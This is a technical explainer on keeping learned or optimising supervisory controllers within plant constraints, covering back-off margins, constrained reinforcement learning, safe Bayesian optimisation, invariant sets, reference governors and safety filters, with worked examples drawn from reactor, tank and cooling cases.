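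Operating at a limit leaves no room for ordinary variation. Suppose readings vary around the target with a standard deviation of 0.5°F. With the target at 45°F, half of them exceed 45°F. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) makes the same point about controllers that satisfy constraints only on average. Process engineers therefore use a back-off, which means that they tighten the limit the optimiser sees:

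target ≤ limit − b

The back-off b depends on how often the plant may exceed the real limit and on what engineers know about the variation. If it follows a normal distribution, b is a fixed number of standard deviations. Otherwise they can use the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with standard deviation σ:

b = σ × √( (1 − p) / p )

where p is the permitted probability of exceeding the limit.

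| Permitted probability | Back-off, normal distribution | Back-off, any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8°F | 2.2°F |
| 1% | 1.2°F | 5.0°F |

If each degree of margin takes 2% of the plant's energy, limiting the failure rate to 1% takes about 2.3% of the energy with the normal assumption and about 10% without it. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) calls the distribution-free margins overly conservative and multiplies them by a tuned factor between 0 and 1. Any factor below 1 loses the inequality's guarantee, so the smaller margin must be tested separately. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) describes the same trade-off, builds back-offs into constrained training, and reports satisfying constraints with probabilities of up to 99% in its case studies.

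Better inner control reduces the back-off needed. If retuning halves the variation, the back-off b also halves, and the supervisor can set targets closer to the limit at the same risk. Rosenthal recommends back-off as the first remedy for the distillation column and suggests basing it on the measured overshoot and settling errors. A purity target of 98.9% would leave a margin larger than the largest of those errors, but Rosenthal did not test this change.

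A fixed back-off for overshoot has to cover the largest step the supervisor might take. In the tank example, a step from 20°C needs a back-off of about 1.3°C, which would then apply even when the tank is already warm and the supervisor changes the target by only half a degree. A reference governor can avoid applying the largest back-off to every step by calculating how much each one needs.

A back-off based on routine variation also does not correct for the optimiser's tendency to select points where the model is wrong. At the largest budget that Thind and colleagues tested, the chosen points still violated constraints 20 to 26% of the time when a constant was added to the margin. At the same cost, a correction fitted to the model's errors at the points the optimiser chose reduced this to 7 to 10%. Some simpler methods did slightly better on the water network, where the original model was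 already very accurate.

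## Can a supervisor be trained to respect constraints?

Besides restraining a supervisor from outside with a back-off, designers can build the constraints into its training, so that it learns to choose targets that keep the plant within them. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, where a constraint holds on average, from hard safety, where it holds at every step. They write that chemical plants typically need hard safety both during and after training, but that standard methods mainly offer statistical safety after training.

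### A price on violations

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within a limit d. The cost measures violations, for example the minutes per day that a building's supply water spends above 45°F. Many methods turn this into an ordinary training problem by maximising the Lagrangian:

average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

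The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price on each minute of violation. Training adjusts the policy and the price at different speeds. The policy first takes many steps towards a higher Lagrangian at a fixed price. Then the program changes the price a little:

λ(next) = max{ 0, λ + η × (average cost − d) }

where η is a small step size. If the water is too warm too often, the price rises until the energy saved no longer pays for the violations. Convergence proofs have needed the price to change more slowly than the policy, much as a supervisor has to be slower than its inner loop.

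Even when training succeeds, the policy meets the limit only on average. If the limit d is five minutes a day, the policy could keep the water below 45°F for 99 days and leave it too warm for 500 minutes on the hundredth.

### A supervisor for a nuclear power plant

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) required more than good average performance from a learned policy supervising a simulated 320 MW reactor cooled by molten salt. The policy chooses the power target as grid demand changes. One PID controller adjusts the nuclear reaction to follow that target, and two others run pumps to maintain the core's inlet and outlet temperatures.

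Those three loops control the primary circuit. Nothing directly controls the temperatures in the secondary circuit. They settle at new values after every change in power, and repeated swings can damage components. Sun and colleagues therefore set a minimum inlet temperature and a maximum outlet temperature for the secondary side of the heat exchanger. Both limits could change during a run.

One run of the detailed simulator, SAM, takes days, and training used 21,600 runs. The researchers therefore trained the policy on a much simpler surrogate model, which they fitted to SAM data with SINDYc, a method that describes how a system changes over time using equations with few terms.

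Their chance constraint applies to a whole run:

P(both temperatures stay within their limits throughout) ≥ 1 − 2δ

where the designer chooses δ. Training can't easily improve this probability directly, because each run either breaks a limit or doesn't, which gives no usable slope. Sun and colleagues replaced it with a stricter condition. The chance of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violating steps, so it is enough to keep that number at or below δ for each limit. They then tightened the condition again to allow for discounting, which gives later steps less weight.

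The replacement constraint can be much stricter than the original. With δ at 0.05, the original requires at least 90% of runs to be free of violations. If violations come in stretches of 100 steps, the replacement allows each limit to be broken in only one run in 2,000.

The multipliers start at zero, so the policy first learns to follow the grid's requests and ignores the temperatures. After that, the multipliers can only rise. This stops training from swinging between safe and unsafe policies, but a multiplier that rises too far early on can't come back down, like an integral term that never unwinds.

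In one test, grid demand fell over several ramps. The policy followed the demand until about 2,100 seconds, when a further reduction in power would have taken a secondary temperature past its limit. It then stopped following the demand exactly, and the temperatures stayed within their limits.

Sun and colleagues compared the learned multipliers with fixed ones over 30 test runs, using a score that combines the error in following the grid's request with the number of violations.

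| Multiplier | Score (higher is better) | Mean distance past the limits | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | −251.84 | 0.000033 | 0.15% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | −1,600.28 | 0.6652 | 36.98% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | −746.00 | 0.2611 | 9.23% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | −261.85 | 0.000051 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | −258.42 | 0.000036 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | −273.03 | 0.000095 | 0.49% |

A badly chosen penalty weight on constraint violations does great harm, but the best fixed weight performs almost as well as a learned one. Learning the weight (the multiplier) mainly saves the engineer a search. The choice of network mattered more than whether the weight was learned. Giving the policy a memory of past readings raised the share of time in violation from 0.15% to 7.96% under the same training method.

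The results also don't show that the policy met its chance constraint. A run on the surrogate has 2,250 steps, so 0.15% of the time is about 3.4 violating steps per run. The constraint is only meaningful if δ is below 0.5, and the stricter training condition then allows fewer than one violating step per run across both limits. The policy therefore missed the condition it was trained on. It may still have met the original constraint if the violations fell in only a few of the 30 runs, but Sun and colleagues report only the share of time in violation, not the share of runs without violations.

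The hardest test was the move to SAM, for which the researchers trained a new policy at SAM's finer time resolution and capped how far the power target could change at each step. The policy followed grid demand until the secondary inlet temperature approached its limit. The power target then began to oscillate, which destabilized other parts of the plant. Sun and colleagues suspect that the surrogate was the cause, because it had been trained only on smooth changes in power. In SAM, a sharp change in the nuclear reaction can make power grow exponentially.

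The policy probably also has a steep slope near a limit, where it switches from following the grid to protecting a temperature. A cap on the rate of change can shrink the resulting swing, as in the cooling-coil example, but it doesn't remove the steep slope that causes it.

### Why multipliers oscillate

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the standard update of the multiplier λ is integral control, because it adds up the excess cost. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above its limit, so it peaks just when the cost has fallen to the limit and no longer needs pushing down. The cost then falls too far, the multiplier drops, and the violations return.

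In the simplest case, the excess cost g behaves like a weight on a spring:

g″ + A × g′ + α × g = 0

Each prime stands for a rate of change over training time. A is the friction, which comes from how sharply the reward falls from its peak, and α is the learning rate of the multiplier. The damping ratio is A/(2√α), or 0.25 if A is 1 and α is 4. If training starts with the cost one unit above the limit, the cost falls to 0.44 below it and then climbs back to 0.20 above it. Cutting α to 0.25 removes the overshoot. But the cost then takes about ten times as long to come within 5% of the limit as it took to reach the limit before, and the policy breaks the constraint throughout.

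Stooke and colleagues add a term proportional to the present excess, which raises the friction from A to A + β, where β is the term's strength. With β at 2, the damping ratio is 0.75, and the cost falls only 0.03 below the limit, then rises to less than 0.001 above it. They also add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost changes. In this simple case, it acts like extra weight on the spring, so it slows the swings without damping them better. It can help by anticipating changes when the constraint is curved, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability.

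On a simulated robot task, the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training, while the PID version damped the oscillations and broke the constraint far less often. This difference matters most for a supervisor that learns on the working plant. A policy can break limits harmlessly while training on a simulator, but the engineer still has to avoid stopping training at a bad point in the oscillation. In either case, the constraint still applies to average cost.

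### Searching only where the plant seems safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation is designed to avoid constraint violations in every trial. It starts from a setting that engineers know to be safe and tests new ones only if a statistical model predicts that they are safe too. Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known version, SafeOpt, in 2015.

The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and an uncertainty σ for every setting. Both depend on how closely the setting correlates with those already tested. A common choice for the correlation between two settings a distance s apart is

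ρ = e^( −s² / (2ℓ²) )

where ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which results stay similar. The program treats a setting as safe if the predicted safety margin minus β × σ is at least zero. Here β sets the width of the confidence band.

Suppose a supervisor chooses a chilled-water target, and the margin is how far the warmest room stays below its limit. Before any test, the model predicts a margin of zero with a σ of 2°F everywhere, and ℓ is 3°F. A noiseless test at 46°F shows a margin of 3°F. At other targets, the predicted margin is then 3ρ, with a σ of 2√(1 − ρ²). With β at 2, a target counts as safe if

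3ρ ≥ 4√(1 − ρ²)

which holds when ρ is at least 0.8, or within about 2°F of the tested target. The set believed safe runs from 44 to 48°F. If a test at 48°F then shows a margin of 2.4°F, the upper edge moves to about 49.6°F. The set expands in this way, one edge at a time, and the program can look for the cheapest target inside it.

The calculation depends heavily on ℓ. If the engineer sets ℓ to 6°F, the first safe range becomes 42 to 50°F, even though there is no new evidence. If the real margin reaches zero at 49°F, the program could test 50°F and overheat the room.

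The formal guarantee says that every tested setting is safe with a chosen probability, provided that the kernel (the correlation rule) is right and the noise rarely takes extreme values. It also needs a bound B on how irregular the true function is, measured by what mathematicians call its RKHS norm. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, use a standard formula for the width of the band:

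β = B + R × √( 2 × (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

R is the noise level, γ measures how much the tests could have revealed, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Without noise, β equals B, so the example's β of 2 is valid only if B is at most 2. If B is 5, the first safe range shrinks from 2°F to 0.9°F on either side.

Engineers rarely know B. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, reports that most practical studies fix β at a value such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce cautious behaviour. The review cites one study in which wrong model settings led to safety violations. It also describes a newer method that needs only bounded noise and a limit on how steeply the safety margin can change. If the margin at one target is 3°F and can't fall by more than 1.5°F per degree of change in the target, every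 target within 2°F of that one is safe. Engineers still have to find the limit, perhaps from a simulation.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that repeatedly expanding the starting set eventually covers, to a chosen accuracy, every setting the method can safely reach from it. But *BOATS* (2024) notes that the safe settings may form separate ranges. If targets of 42 to 46°F and 50 to 52°F are safe but those in between are not, a search that starts at 44°F may never find the second range.

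Wang and colleagues tested their version on a real electric motor, where it tuned six gains in the three PI controllers of the inner loops, not their set-points. They counted breaches of soft limits on performance separately from breaches of a hard limit on the motor's signals, and no trial broke the hard limit. This distinction is useful in a plant, where a poor trial wastes some energy but a dangerous one may damage equipment.

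A method designed for safety can cause more violations than an ordinary one. In simulations for *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020), the safety method SafeOpt, with tuned model settings, broke constraints more often than an ordinary method that permits violations during the search. The best controller gains lay far from the constraint, so the ordinary method tended to search away from it, while SafeOpt kept testing points near the boundary to enlarge its safe set. Holding the model settings fixed reduced SafeOpt's violations but slowed its search. For the real machine, the researchers chose the ordinary method with extra safety measures.

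*VABO* allows some constraint violations, up to a set budget. In its simulated cooler, the search could set the expansion valve between 200 and 300 counts, the indoor fan between 300 and 400 rpm and the outdoor fan between 500 and 800 rpm. Each violation uses up the square of its size, so a budget of 10 allows ten violations of one unit but only one of about three. This suits limits that a plant can briefly exceed without harm, but not limits it must never cross.

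### Training inside an invariant set

A plant can be within all its limits even though no controller can keep it there. The drifting plant from the earlier example can't recover once x passes 1. If its safety limit is x = 2, no controller can stop x from reaching that limit once x is at 1.5. A control invariant set excludes such states. From every state in the set, at least one permitted action keeps the next state in the set. For this plant, the largest such set is the range from −1 to 1.

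Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, use such a set in three ways during training. The reward is high when the next state is inside the set and low when it is outside. Every training run starts inside the set. If an action takes the state outside, the program restores the previous state so that the policy can try again.

They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with two states, concentration and temperature. The temperature had to stay between 345 and 355 K, and the policy chose the coolant temperature. They trained 20 policies, each for 10,000 runs of 200 steps. These policies left the set in 8.42% of test runs on average (individual policies ranged from 0.02% to 13.90%), compared with 34.30% for policies trained without it. With five times as much training, the averages fell to 4.84% and 14.58%, respectively.

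So training alone does not guarantee that the plant stays in the set. The guarantee comes from a second stage, which acts as a run-time filter as well as a training method. Before applying an action, the program predicts the next state. If the prediction falls outside the set, the program retrains the policy at that state until it proposes a safe action. With this stage, the plant stayed in the set in all 10,000 runs. Retraining also improved the policy. When Bo and colleagues later tested it without the check, its failure rate had fallen from 7.91% to 0.02%.

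By their theorem, the plant never leaves the set if it starts inside, the model is exact and retraining can continue without limit. They call this stability, but it means only that the state stays in the set, so a plant that oscillates forever inside the set would count as stable.

A second theorem allows for disturbances within a known range, using a smaller set that remains invariant under all of them. The program then solves an optimisation problem at each step to find the worst disturbance for the proposed action. When Bo and colleagues omitted this check, the plant left the set in 28 of 10,000 runs.

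Unlimited retraining is impossible in practice. The reactor needed a new action every six seconds, and each retraining update took about two seconds, which left time for about two updates. After that, the program takes a stored safe action from a backup table. The guarantee therefore depends on the set and the table, and would hold with any policy, however badly trained. Computing the set requires a model of the plant, and it becomes much harder as the number of states grows beyond the reactor's two.

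### Learning the settings of a recipe

The methods described so far let the policy choose a new action at every step. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* confines the policy to a procedure that engineers already use. The study simulated a reactor that makes a polymer in batches. An operating recipe divides each batch into three phases and has 14 adjustable numbers, including how fast the feed increases, the reactor's temperature target and the conditions for ending a phase. Six of the 14 numbers are the proportional and integral gains of the main temperature controller, which sends targets to faster controllers on the cooling jacket and an external heat exchanger.

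The policy sets these numbers at the start of each phase, based on the reactor's state. Ordinary controllers then run the phase to its end. The policy therefore makes 14 choices per batch, and an operator can read each of them.

For comparison, the researchers trained 288 policies that controlled the reactor directly. Only 58 completed all 50 test batches, and the best one broke constraints in 1.54% of the states it visited. The three best recipe policies broke no constraints and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a hand-tuned recipe. Almost all the recipe policies learned to run the reactor at least reasonably well, which suggests that their structure made training easier and that the best results were not just lucky runs.

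But the training included the constraints only as penalties, so no theorem guarantees that the policy will respect them. If the test batches are representative, 50 batches without a violation are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The test also used the same simulator as the training. And because the policy changes controller gains, engineers would have to check that the loops are stable across the whole permitted range of gains.

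### When the plant differs from the training model

The power-plant supervisor became unstable when run on a better simulator, and a theorem about the surrogate couldn't have prevented that. Every method here similarly depends on a simulator, a length scale or an assumed range of disturbances.

Robust training prepares the policy for a range of plants or disturbances instead of one, and it works as long as that range covers the conditions that occur. Suppose the drifting plant has to withstand pushes of up to 0.2. Its invariant set shrinks to between −0.8 and 0.8, because at x = 0.8 the full effort of 1 balances the drift plus the push. A push of 0.3 from there moves x upwards despite full effort. After 1.1 units of time x passes 1, and the plant can't recover even if the push stops.

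Assuming a wider range of disturbances protects against larger ones but shrinks the set, which reduces performance. In Bo and colleagues' reactor, the most profitable steady temperature was 354.98 K, only 0.02 K below the limit. The policies they trained to increase profit settled far from that temperature.

Online correction lets the supervisor keep learning on the real plant. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues describe a study of a biological process in which a policy trained first on an approximate model and then on the true process outperformed model predictive control, which handled the model's errors less well. But the correction has to use real measurements. The retraining in Bo and colleagues' method uses the model's predictions, so it can correct a bad policy but not errors in the model. The policy can learn about a limit from real measurements only if the plant goes near that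 limit.

When engineers can't allow experiments, as is often the case in data centres, a supervisor can learn from past records. Conservative Q-learning, which the survey also covers, deliberately underestimates the value of actions that the records don't contain. This keeps the policy close to what operators have already tried, which is safer but limits how much it can improve.

Margins can absorb some of the remaining error. The survey describes one method that learns to predict the largest future violation and subtracts an adjustable back-off, and another that widens the margin where its model is uncertain. Engineers usually tune these margins on the same model or data that trained the policy. A policy trained to earn as much as possible tends to find the places where that model is too optimistic. Engineers should therefore also test the finished policy on a more detailed simulator and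 record its violations there.

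## How can targets be checked before controllers act on them?

Engineers can put software between the supervisor and the controllers to check each target and then pass it on, change it or block it. This works with any supervisor, including one whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Simple checks test only the target itself, while stronger ones predict how the plant will respond to it. The guarantees of these stronger checks hold only if the prediction is right.

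| Check | Model it needs | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | None | The target stays in its range | The range has to suit the worst starting state |
| Rate limit | None | No single move is too large | Slow response, including slow retreat |
| Projection | Effect of a move on the next reading | The next reading stays within its limit | Ignores later effects |
| Reference governor | Plant and controllers, over the whole response | Constraints hold from now on | Cautious moves |
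| Predictive safety filter | The same, plus a set of states that are safe to end in | Constraints hold from now on | An optimisation at every step |
| Control barrier function | How the plant's state changes from moment to moment | Constraints hold from now on | Finding a valid function |

### Bounds and rate limits

A fixed bound replaces a requested target outside the approved range with the nearest value inside it. This takes two comparisons and no model, but it enforces only an action constraint. In the earlier overshoot example, the tank must stay below 29°C and overshoots by 16% of each step. It would need a target cap of 26.3°C to cover a start from 10°C, so the supervisor could never run it at 28°C.

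A rate limit caps how far the target can move at each update. If a tank with a damping ratio of 0.5 starts at 20°C and settles after every one-degree move, it reaches 28°C in eight moves, and the last one peaks at only 28.2°C. The limit protects less well if the tank doesn't settle between moves. With a damping ratio of 0.1 and a supervisor that switches the target between 27 and 28°C at every half swing, each move is still one degree, but the swings build up until the tank peaks at about 30.7°C. A rate limit also slows the supervisor when a target has to drop quickly.

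### Projection onto a safe set

Projection makes the smallest change to a request that brings the predicted reading back within its limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed a fast version with data-centre cooling as one of its intended uses. Let a be the list of requested moves, c the present reading, C its limit, and g the list of how much each move shifts the next reading. The correction is

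λ = max{ 0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g) }

applied moves = a − λ × g

Suppose a reading is 44°F, its limit is 45°F, and the supervisor wants to raise two targets by 2 and 1 degrees. If g is (0.6, 0.3), the predicted reading is 45.5°F. The formula gives λ = 1.11 and cuts the moves to 1.33 and 0.67 degrees, which lowers the prediction to the 45°F limit. The first target takes the larger cut because it affects the reading more.

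A neural network estimates g from the plant's state. Dalal and colleagues trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each simulated task and report no constraint violations during the later reinforcement learning. The short formula assumes that at most one constraint is active at a time. If more than one is active, the program has to solve a small optimisation problem or try the possible combinations.

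The method also assumes that a change in the next step or two can still prevent a violation. If the tank's temperature takes ten minutes to complete one full swing, a request for 28°C brings it to only 21.6°C after one minute, so a one-minute prediction shows no violation. The projection would change the request only near the limit, when the tank is already warming quickly. Dalal and colleagues therefore leave some slack in the limits to allow for inertia.

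### The reference governor

A reference governor predicts the whole response before it changes the target. Let v be the target now in force and r the one the supervisor requests. The governor considers the targets between them:

v + κ × (r − v), with κ from 0 to 1

A reference governor considers candidate targets between the old target and the requested one. Each candidate has a value κ, from 0 for keeping the old target to 1 for accepting the request unchanged. For each candidate, the governor predicts how the plant would respond if the target stayed there indefinitely. It then applies the largest κ for which the predicted response never breaks a constraint.

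If the inner loop is linear, the effect of a new target simply adds to the response already under way. Write y₀(t) for the predicted reading under the old target and s(t) for the response to a one-degree step. For an upward request and an upper limit Y, the prediction is admissible if

y₀(t) + κ × (r − v) × s(t) ≤ Y at every future time t

Each time t therefore gives a ceiling on κ:

κ ≤ (Y − y₀(t)) / ((r − v) × s(t))

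The governor applies the lowest of these ceilings, or 1 if they are all above 1. For the tank at rest at 20°C with a request for 28°C, y₀ is always 20 and s peaks at 1.163. The lowest ceiling is 9/(8 × 1.163), or about 0.97, so the governor applies a target of 27.7°C.

The tank's temperature then rises towards a peak of exactly 29°C. Until it gets there, any increase in the target would push the peak over the limit, so κ is zero. After the peak, the governor can apply the full requested target of 28°C, because a tank cooling from 29°C towards 28°C oscillates around that target by less than a degree. The target reaches 28°C half an oscillation late, whereas a fixed cap of 27.7°C would never have allowed it.

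### Why the old target stays safe

The governor's guarantee comes from the maximal output admissible set. This set contains every pair of a state x and a target v such that, if the plant starts at x and the target stays at v, the outputs satisfy the constraints at all future times. For the tank at rest at a temperature T below 29°C, the highest admissible target is

v = (29 + 0.163T) / 1.163

which is 27.7°C from 20°C and 28.6°C from 26°C. When the tank is moving, x has to include how fast its temperature is changing.

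Suppose the current state and target v are in the set, and the governor keeps v for one more step. The response from the next state is the rest of a response that never breaks a constraint, so the next state and v are also in the set. This means κ = 0 is available at every step, whatever the supervisor requests, and the governor can keep the plant within its constraints indefinitely. This holds only if the start is safe, the prediction is exact, there are no unexpected disturbances and the constraints don't tighten.

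In principle, the definition requires infinitely many checks, one for each future moment. For many stable loops, a finite number is enough if engineers slightly tighten the limit on the settled reading. *A Machine Learning-Based Reference Governor for Nonlinear Systems* (Ayubirad and Ossareh, 2024) uses a horizon of two to five times the plant's time constant.

When the plant is nonlinear and the simple ratio doesn't apply, a program can find κ by simulation. It first simulates the response at κ = 1. If that breaks a constraint, it tries 0.5, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest value that passed and the smallest that failed. For the tank, seven simulations give a κ of 0.953 and a target of 27.6°C, slightly below the exact answer. Repeating this at every update may be too slow for a car, but five minutes between targets is plenty of time for a building supervisor.

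The same κ applies to all targets, so if a supervisor requests changes to seven targets and one change is unsafe, the governor reduces all seven. A variant called the command governor chooses each target separately by solving an optimisation problem.

### A governor over a simulated reactor

Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, tested a scalar governor in the SAM simulator on the type of molten-salt reactor that Sun and colleagues later used. The simulated reactor had the same three PID loops and no direct control of the secondary circuit. Without a governor, a 40% cut in power lowered the temperature at the heat exchanger's secondary inlet by about 2.2°C.

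The governor used a linear model with 13 states, fitted to 22 simulated runs, to make its predictions. Three of the states are concentrations of fission products that release neutrons after a delay. No sensor measures them, so a Kalman filter (a program that estimates hidden states from measurements) inferred them from the reactor's power.

In the test, the requested power fell from 100% to 60% at 5% a minute, and the secondary inlet had to stay above 428.23°C. After 347 seconds the governor stopped the reduction while the inlet was still above its limit. Heat takes time to travel between the circuits, so the inlet kept cooling and settled around the limit. At 700 seconds Dave and colleagues lowered the limit by 0.25°C. The governor immediately let the power fall further, then stopped it again. They didn't test a sudden tightening of the limit, which could make even a previously accepted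 target inadmissible.

Sensor noise made the governor much more conservative. With noise of up to about 0.5°C in the temperature measurements, it kept the inlet 0.5°C above its limit, a margin equal to nearly a quarter of the 2.2°C drop it was managing.

Dave and colleagues sent the governor's targets to the detailed SAM simulation, so their test included the linear model's errors, but it covered only one type of transient. They never updated the model during operation, and they warn that fuel burn-up and fouling could make it inaccurate over weeks or months. They don't intend the governor to replace the plant protection system, which trips the reactor. Operators can also bypass the governor and set targets by hand.

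### Predictive filters and barrier functions

A governor assumes that the target will never change again, which rules out moves that would be safe with a later correction. A predictive safety filter plans the correction too. At each step it looks for a sequence of N actions that satisfies three conditions:

- Every predicted state and action stays within its constraints.
- The last predicted state lies in a terminal set, from which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.
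- The first action is as close as possible to the request.

The filter applies only the first action in its plan, then makes a new plan at the next step. For a supervisor, the actions are targets, so the model has to describe the plant together with its controllers. In the tank example, the filter could apply the full 28°C for the first minute because its plan includes a slightly lower target before the peak.

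The argument for the filter's safety resembles the one for the governor. If the filter finds no better plan, it can follow the rest of the old one and then hand over to the terminal controller. But the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the computing time is substantial and hard to predict, according to *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

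A control barrier function replaces the long prediction with one inequality. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then permits only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The plant may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as h shrinks, so it never crosses. Take a simpler tank that doesn't overshoot and has a time constant of five minutes. With h = 29 − x, where x is the temperature, the inequality becomes

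r ≤ x + 5α × (29 − x)

If α is 0.1 per minute, the highest permitted target is 24.5°C when the tank is at 20°C and 28.5°C when it is at 28°C. If α is 0.2 per minute, the highest permitted target is 29°C whatever the tank's temperature.

The online check takes little computation, but finding a valid h can be difficult. The function 29 − x doesn't work for the tank that overshoots. In that tank, the target affects how quickly the warming speeds up or slows down, so the target doesn't appear in the inequality, and h has to include the rate of warming.

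The barrier inequality can also require more output than the actuator can deliver. The actuator in the earlier drifting plant can deliver at most 1 in either direction, but if an engineer uses h = 2 − x with α = 1 to keep x below 2, the inequality requires an output of −1.2 at x = 1.6. The barrier-function filter that Muraccioli and colleagues tested on a humanoid robot reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

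### A governor that learns from trials

Any of these predictions can be wrong. If the tank overshoots by 25% instead of 16%, the governor's first target of 27.7°C produces a peak of 29.7°C.

*Safe Learning Reference Governor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the model with trials on the plant and a bound on how sharply the plant's behaviour can change. The method's central quantity, D, is the largest distance the output moves from its old settled value after a change of target. The change is safe if D is no greater than the distance from the old settled value to the nearest limit.

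Nobody knows D in advance, but engineers supply a constant L that limits how fast it can grow with the size of the step. For a tank at rest, D is at most L times the step. If L = 2 and the limit is 9°C above a starting temperature of 20°C, the first step can be 4.5°C. The tank peaks 5.2°C above its starting point, which leaves 3.8°C to spare, so the next step from 20°C can be longer by 3.8/2, or 1.9°C. Over successive trials from 20°C, the permitted target rises from 24.5 to 26.4 to 27.2°C and approaches 27.7°C, and no trial exceeds the limit.

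Liu and colleagues prove that the constraints hold both during and after learning, however short the training. As with the ordinary governor, the old target is the fallback. The proof assumes that:

- The loop settles at one state for each constant target, from any starting state.
- Training starts from a safe, settled state.
- Sensors can measure the whole state.
- The settled output for each target is known.
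- L is large enough.

The plant in the proof also has no disturbances.

One test of the method used a simulated fuel truck with a half-full tank, where the sloshing fuel makes a rollover more likely. The governor adjusted requested steering angles to limit the share of the truck's weight that shifts to one side, which reaches 1 when the wheels on the other side lift. During training at 25 metres per second, the requested steering-wheel angle switched between 50 degrees left and 50 degrees right every 20 seconds. The truck never exceeded the limit during this training, and the gap between requested and applied steering shrank. The governor had allowed almost no steering before training, but afterwards it let the steering reach the requested angle fairly quickly.

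The choice of L is the weak point, because L must be at least as large as the steepest slope. Liu and colleagues estimated slopes at 80 sampled points, found that L had to be above 0.28, and ran the governor with L set to 0.3 and to 0.5. A sample gives only a lower bound on the steepest slope, so 0.3 leaves little margin if the slope is steeper between those points. In the tank, L has to be at least 1.163. With L = 1, the first trial would have applied the full 28°C and broken the limit.

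The truck's speed and load also change D, so engineers have to retrain the governor or include both as inputs. When they were included, the estimate of D rose sharply for fast, nearly full trucks, where the program had no nearby measurements. Missing data therefore make this governor more cautious, whereas a search program that relies on fitted predictions may choose a target because its model is wrong about it.

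### Disturbances that no sensor measures

A robust governor tightens the constraints to allow for the worst value an unmeasured disturbance could take at any moment. If stray heat could shift the tank's temperature by 0.5°C either way, the predicted peak must stay below 28.5°C, and the first target from a 20°C start falls to 27.3°C. For a product that must stay between 27 and 29°C, a possible shift of more than 1°C either way would leave no admissible target.

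In *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications*, Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024) reduce this caution for disturbances that may be large but change slowly. A program estimates the disturbance from the measured outputs and the controller cancels the estimated disturbance, so the governor has to allow only for the error in the estimate.

The limits on that error change over time, so a separate admissible set for each time step replaces the single set. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues prove that a target admissible at one step remains admissible at the next for every error within the limits, so the old target is still a safe choice. The sets can be calculated in advance.

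In a simulated aircraft, the pilot requested a pitch angle, and the angle of attack had to stay within 2 degrees. The disturbance could equal up to 26 degrees of elevator movement but change by only about one degree a second. The aircraft violated the constraints without a governor and satisfied them with either the conventional robust governor or the new one. The new governor followed the request faster than the conventional one and used more of the permitted range.

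The proof covers linear plants and requires correct limits on the disturbance's size, its rate of change and the initial estimation error. If a pump fails suddenly, the disturbance may change faster than the assumed rate, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. The method also needs an inner controller that cancels the estimated disturbance, so an owner may have to alter controllers that the supervisor was meant to leave unchanged.

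### Models that change while running

An adaptive governor updates its model from live data. This should reduce model error, but the governor can no longer rely on the usual fallback of keeping the old target. Suppose it has just moved the tank's target to 27.7°C when new data raise the estimated overshoot from 16% to 25%. At that target, the predicted peak is now 29.7°C. The target needs to drop to about 27.2°C, but the ordinary rule can only choose values between 27.7°C and the requested 28°C.

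Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, address this case. Their governor searches the whole permitted range instead of the line between the old and requested targets. Among the targets that satisfy the constraints under the latest model, it applies the one closest to the request, with an optional penalty for large changes. If none qualifies, it minimises

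sum of squared predicted violations + ρ × (target − request)²

where the small weight ρ makes the request a secondary concern.

Oveissi and Goel tested the method in simulations of a two-state linear system, a nonlinear oscillator, and a nonlinear fluid flow model with 100 states, of which the controller measured seven. In both nonlinear simulations, there was a period when no target satisfied the predicted constraints, but they report that the constrained output still stayed within its limit. They had no true model of the plant, and they do not claim to guarantee constraint satisfaction or stability.

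The fallback formula must also be used carefully where even a brief violation is dangerous. Because it squares each violation, one step at 3°C over the limit has a penalty of 9, while ten steps at 1°C over have a total penalty of 10, so the governor would select the shorter, larger violation. That may be acceptable for a room, but not for a vessel that fails above a certain pressure.

### Filters that are themselves learned

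A neural network can imitate a governor much faster than the governor can run its simulations, but a small error in the network's output may break a constraint. Ayubirad and Ossareh therefore use the network's target only as a first guess. Their program simulates the plant once with that target and calculates how much changing the target would change each predicted reading. It then adjusts the target until every predicted reading stays within its limit, with a margin for the error in this linear estimate. They tested the method on a simulated fuel cell for cars and found that it enforced the constraints even with a poorly trained network. The method guarantees this only if the plant model is accurate and the bound on the estimation error is correct.

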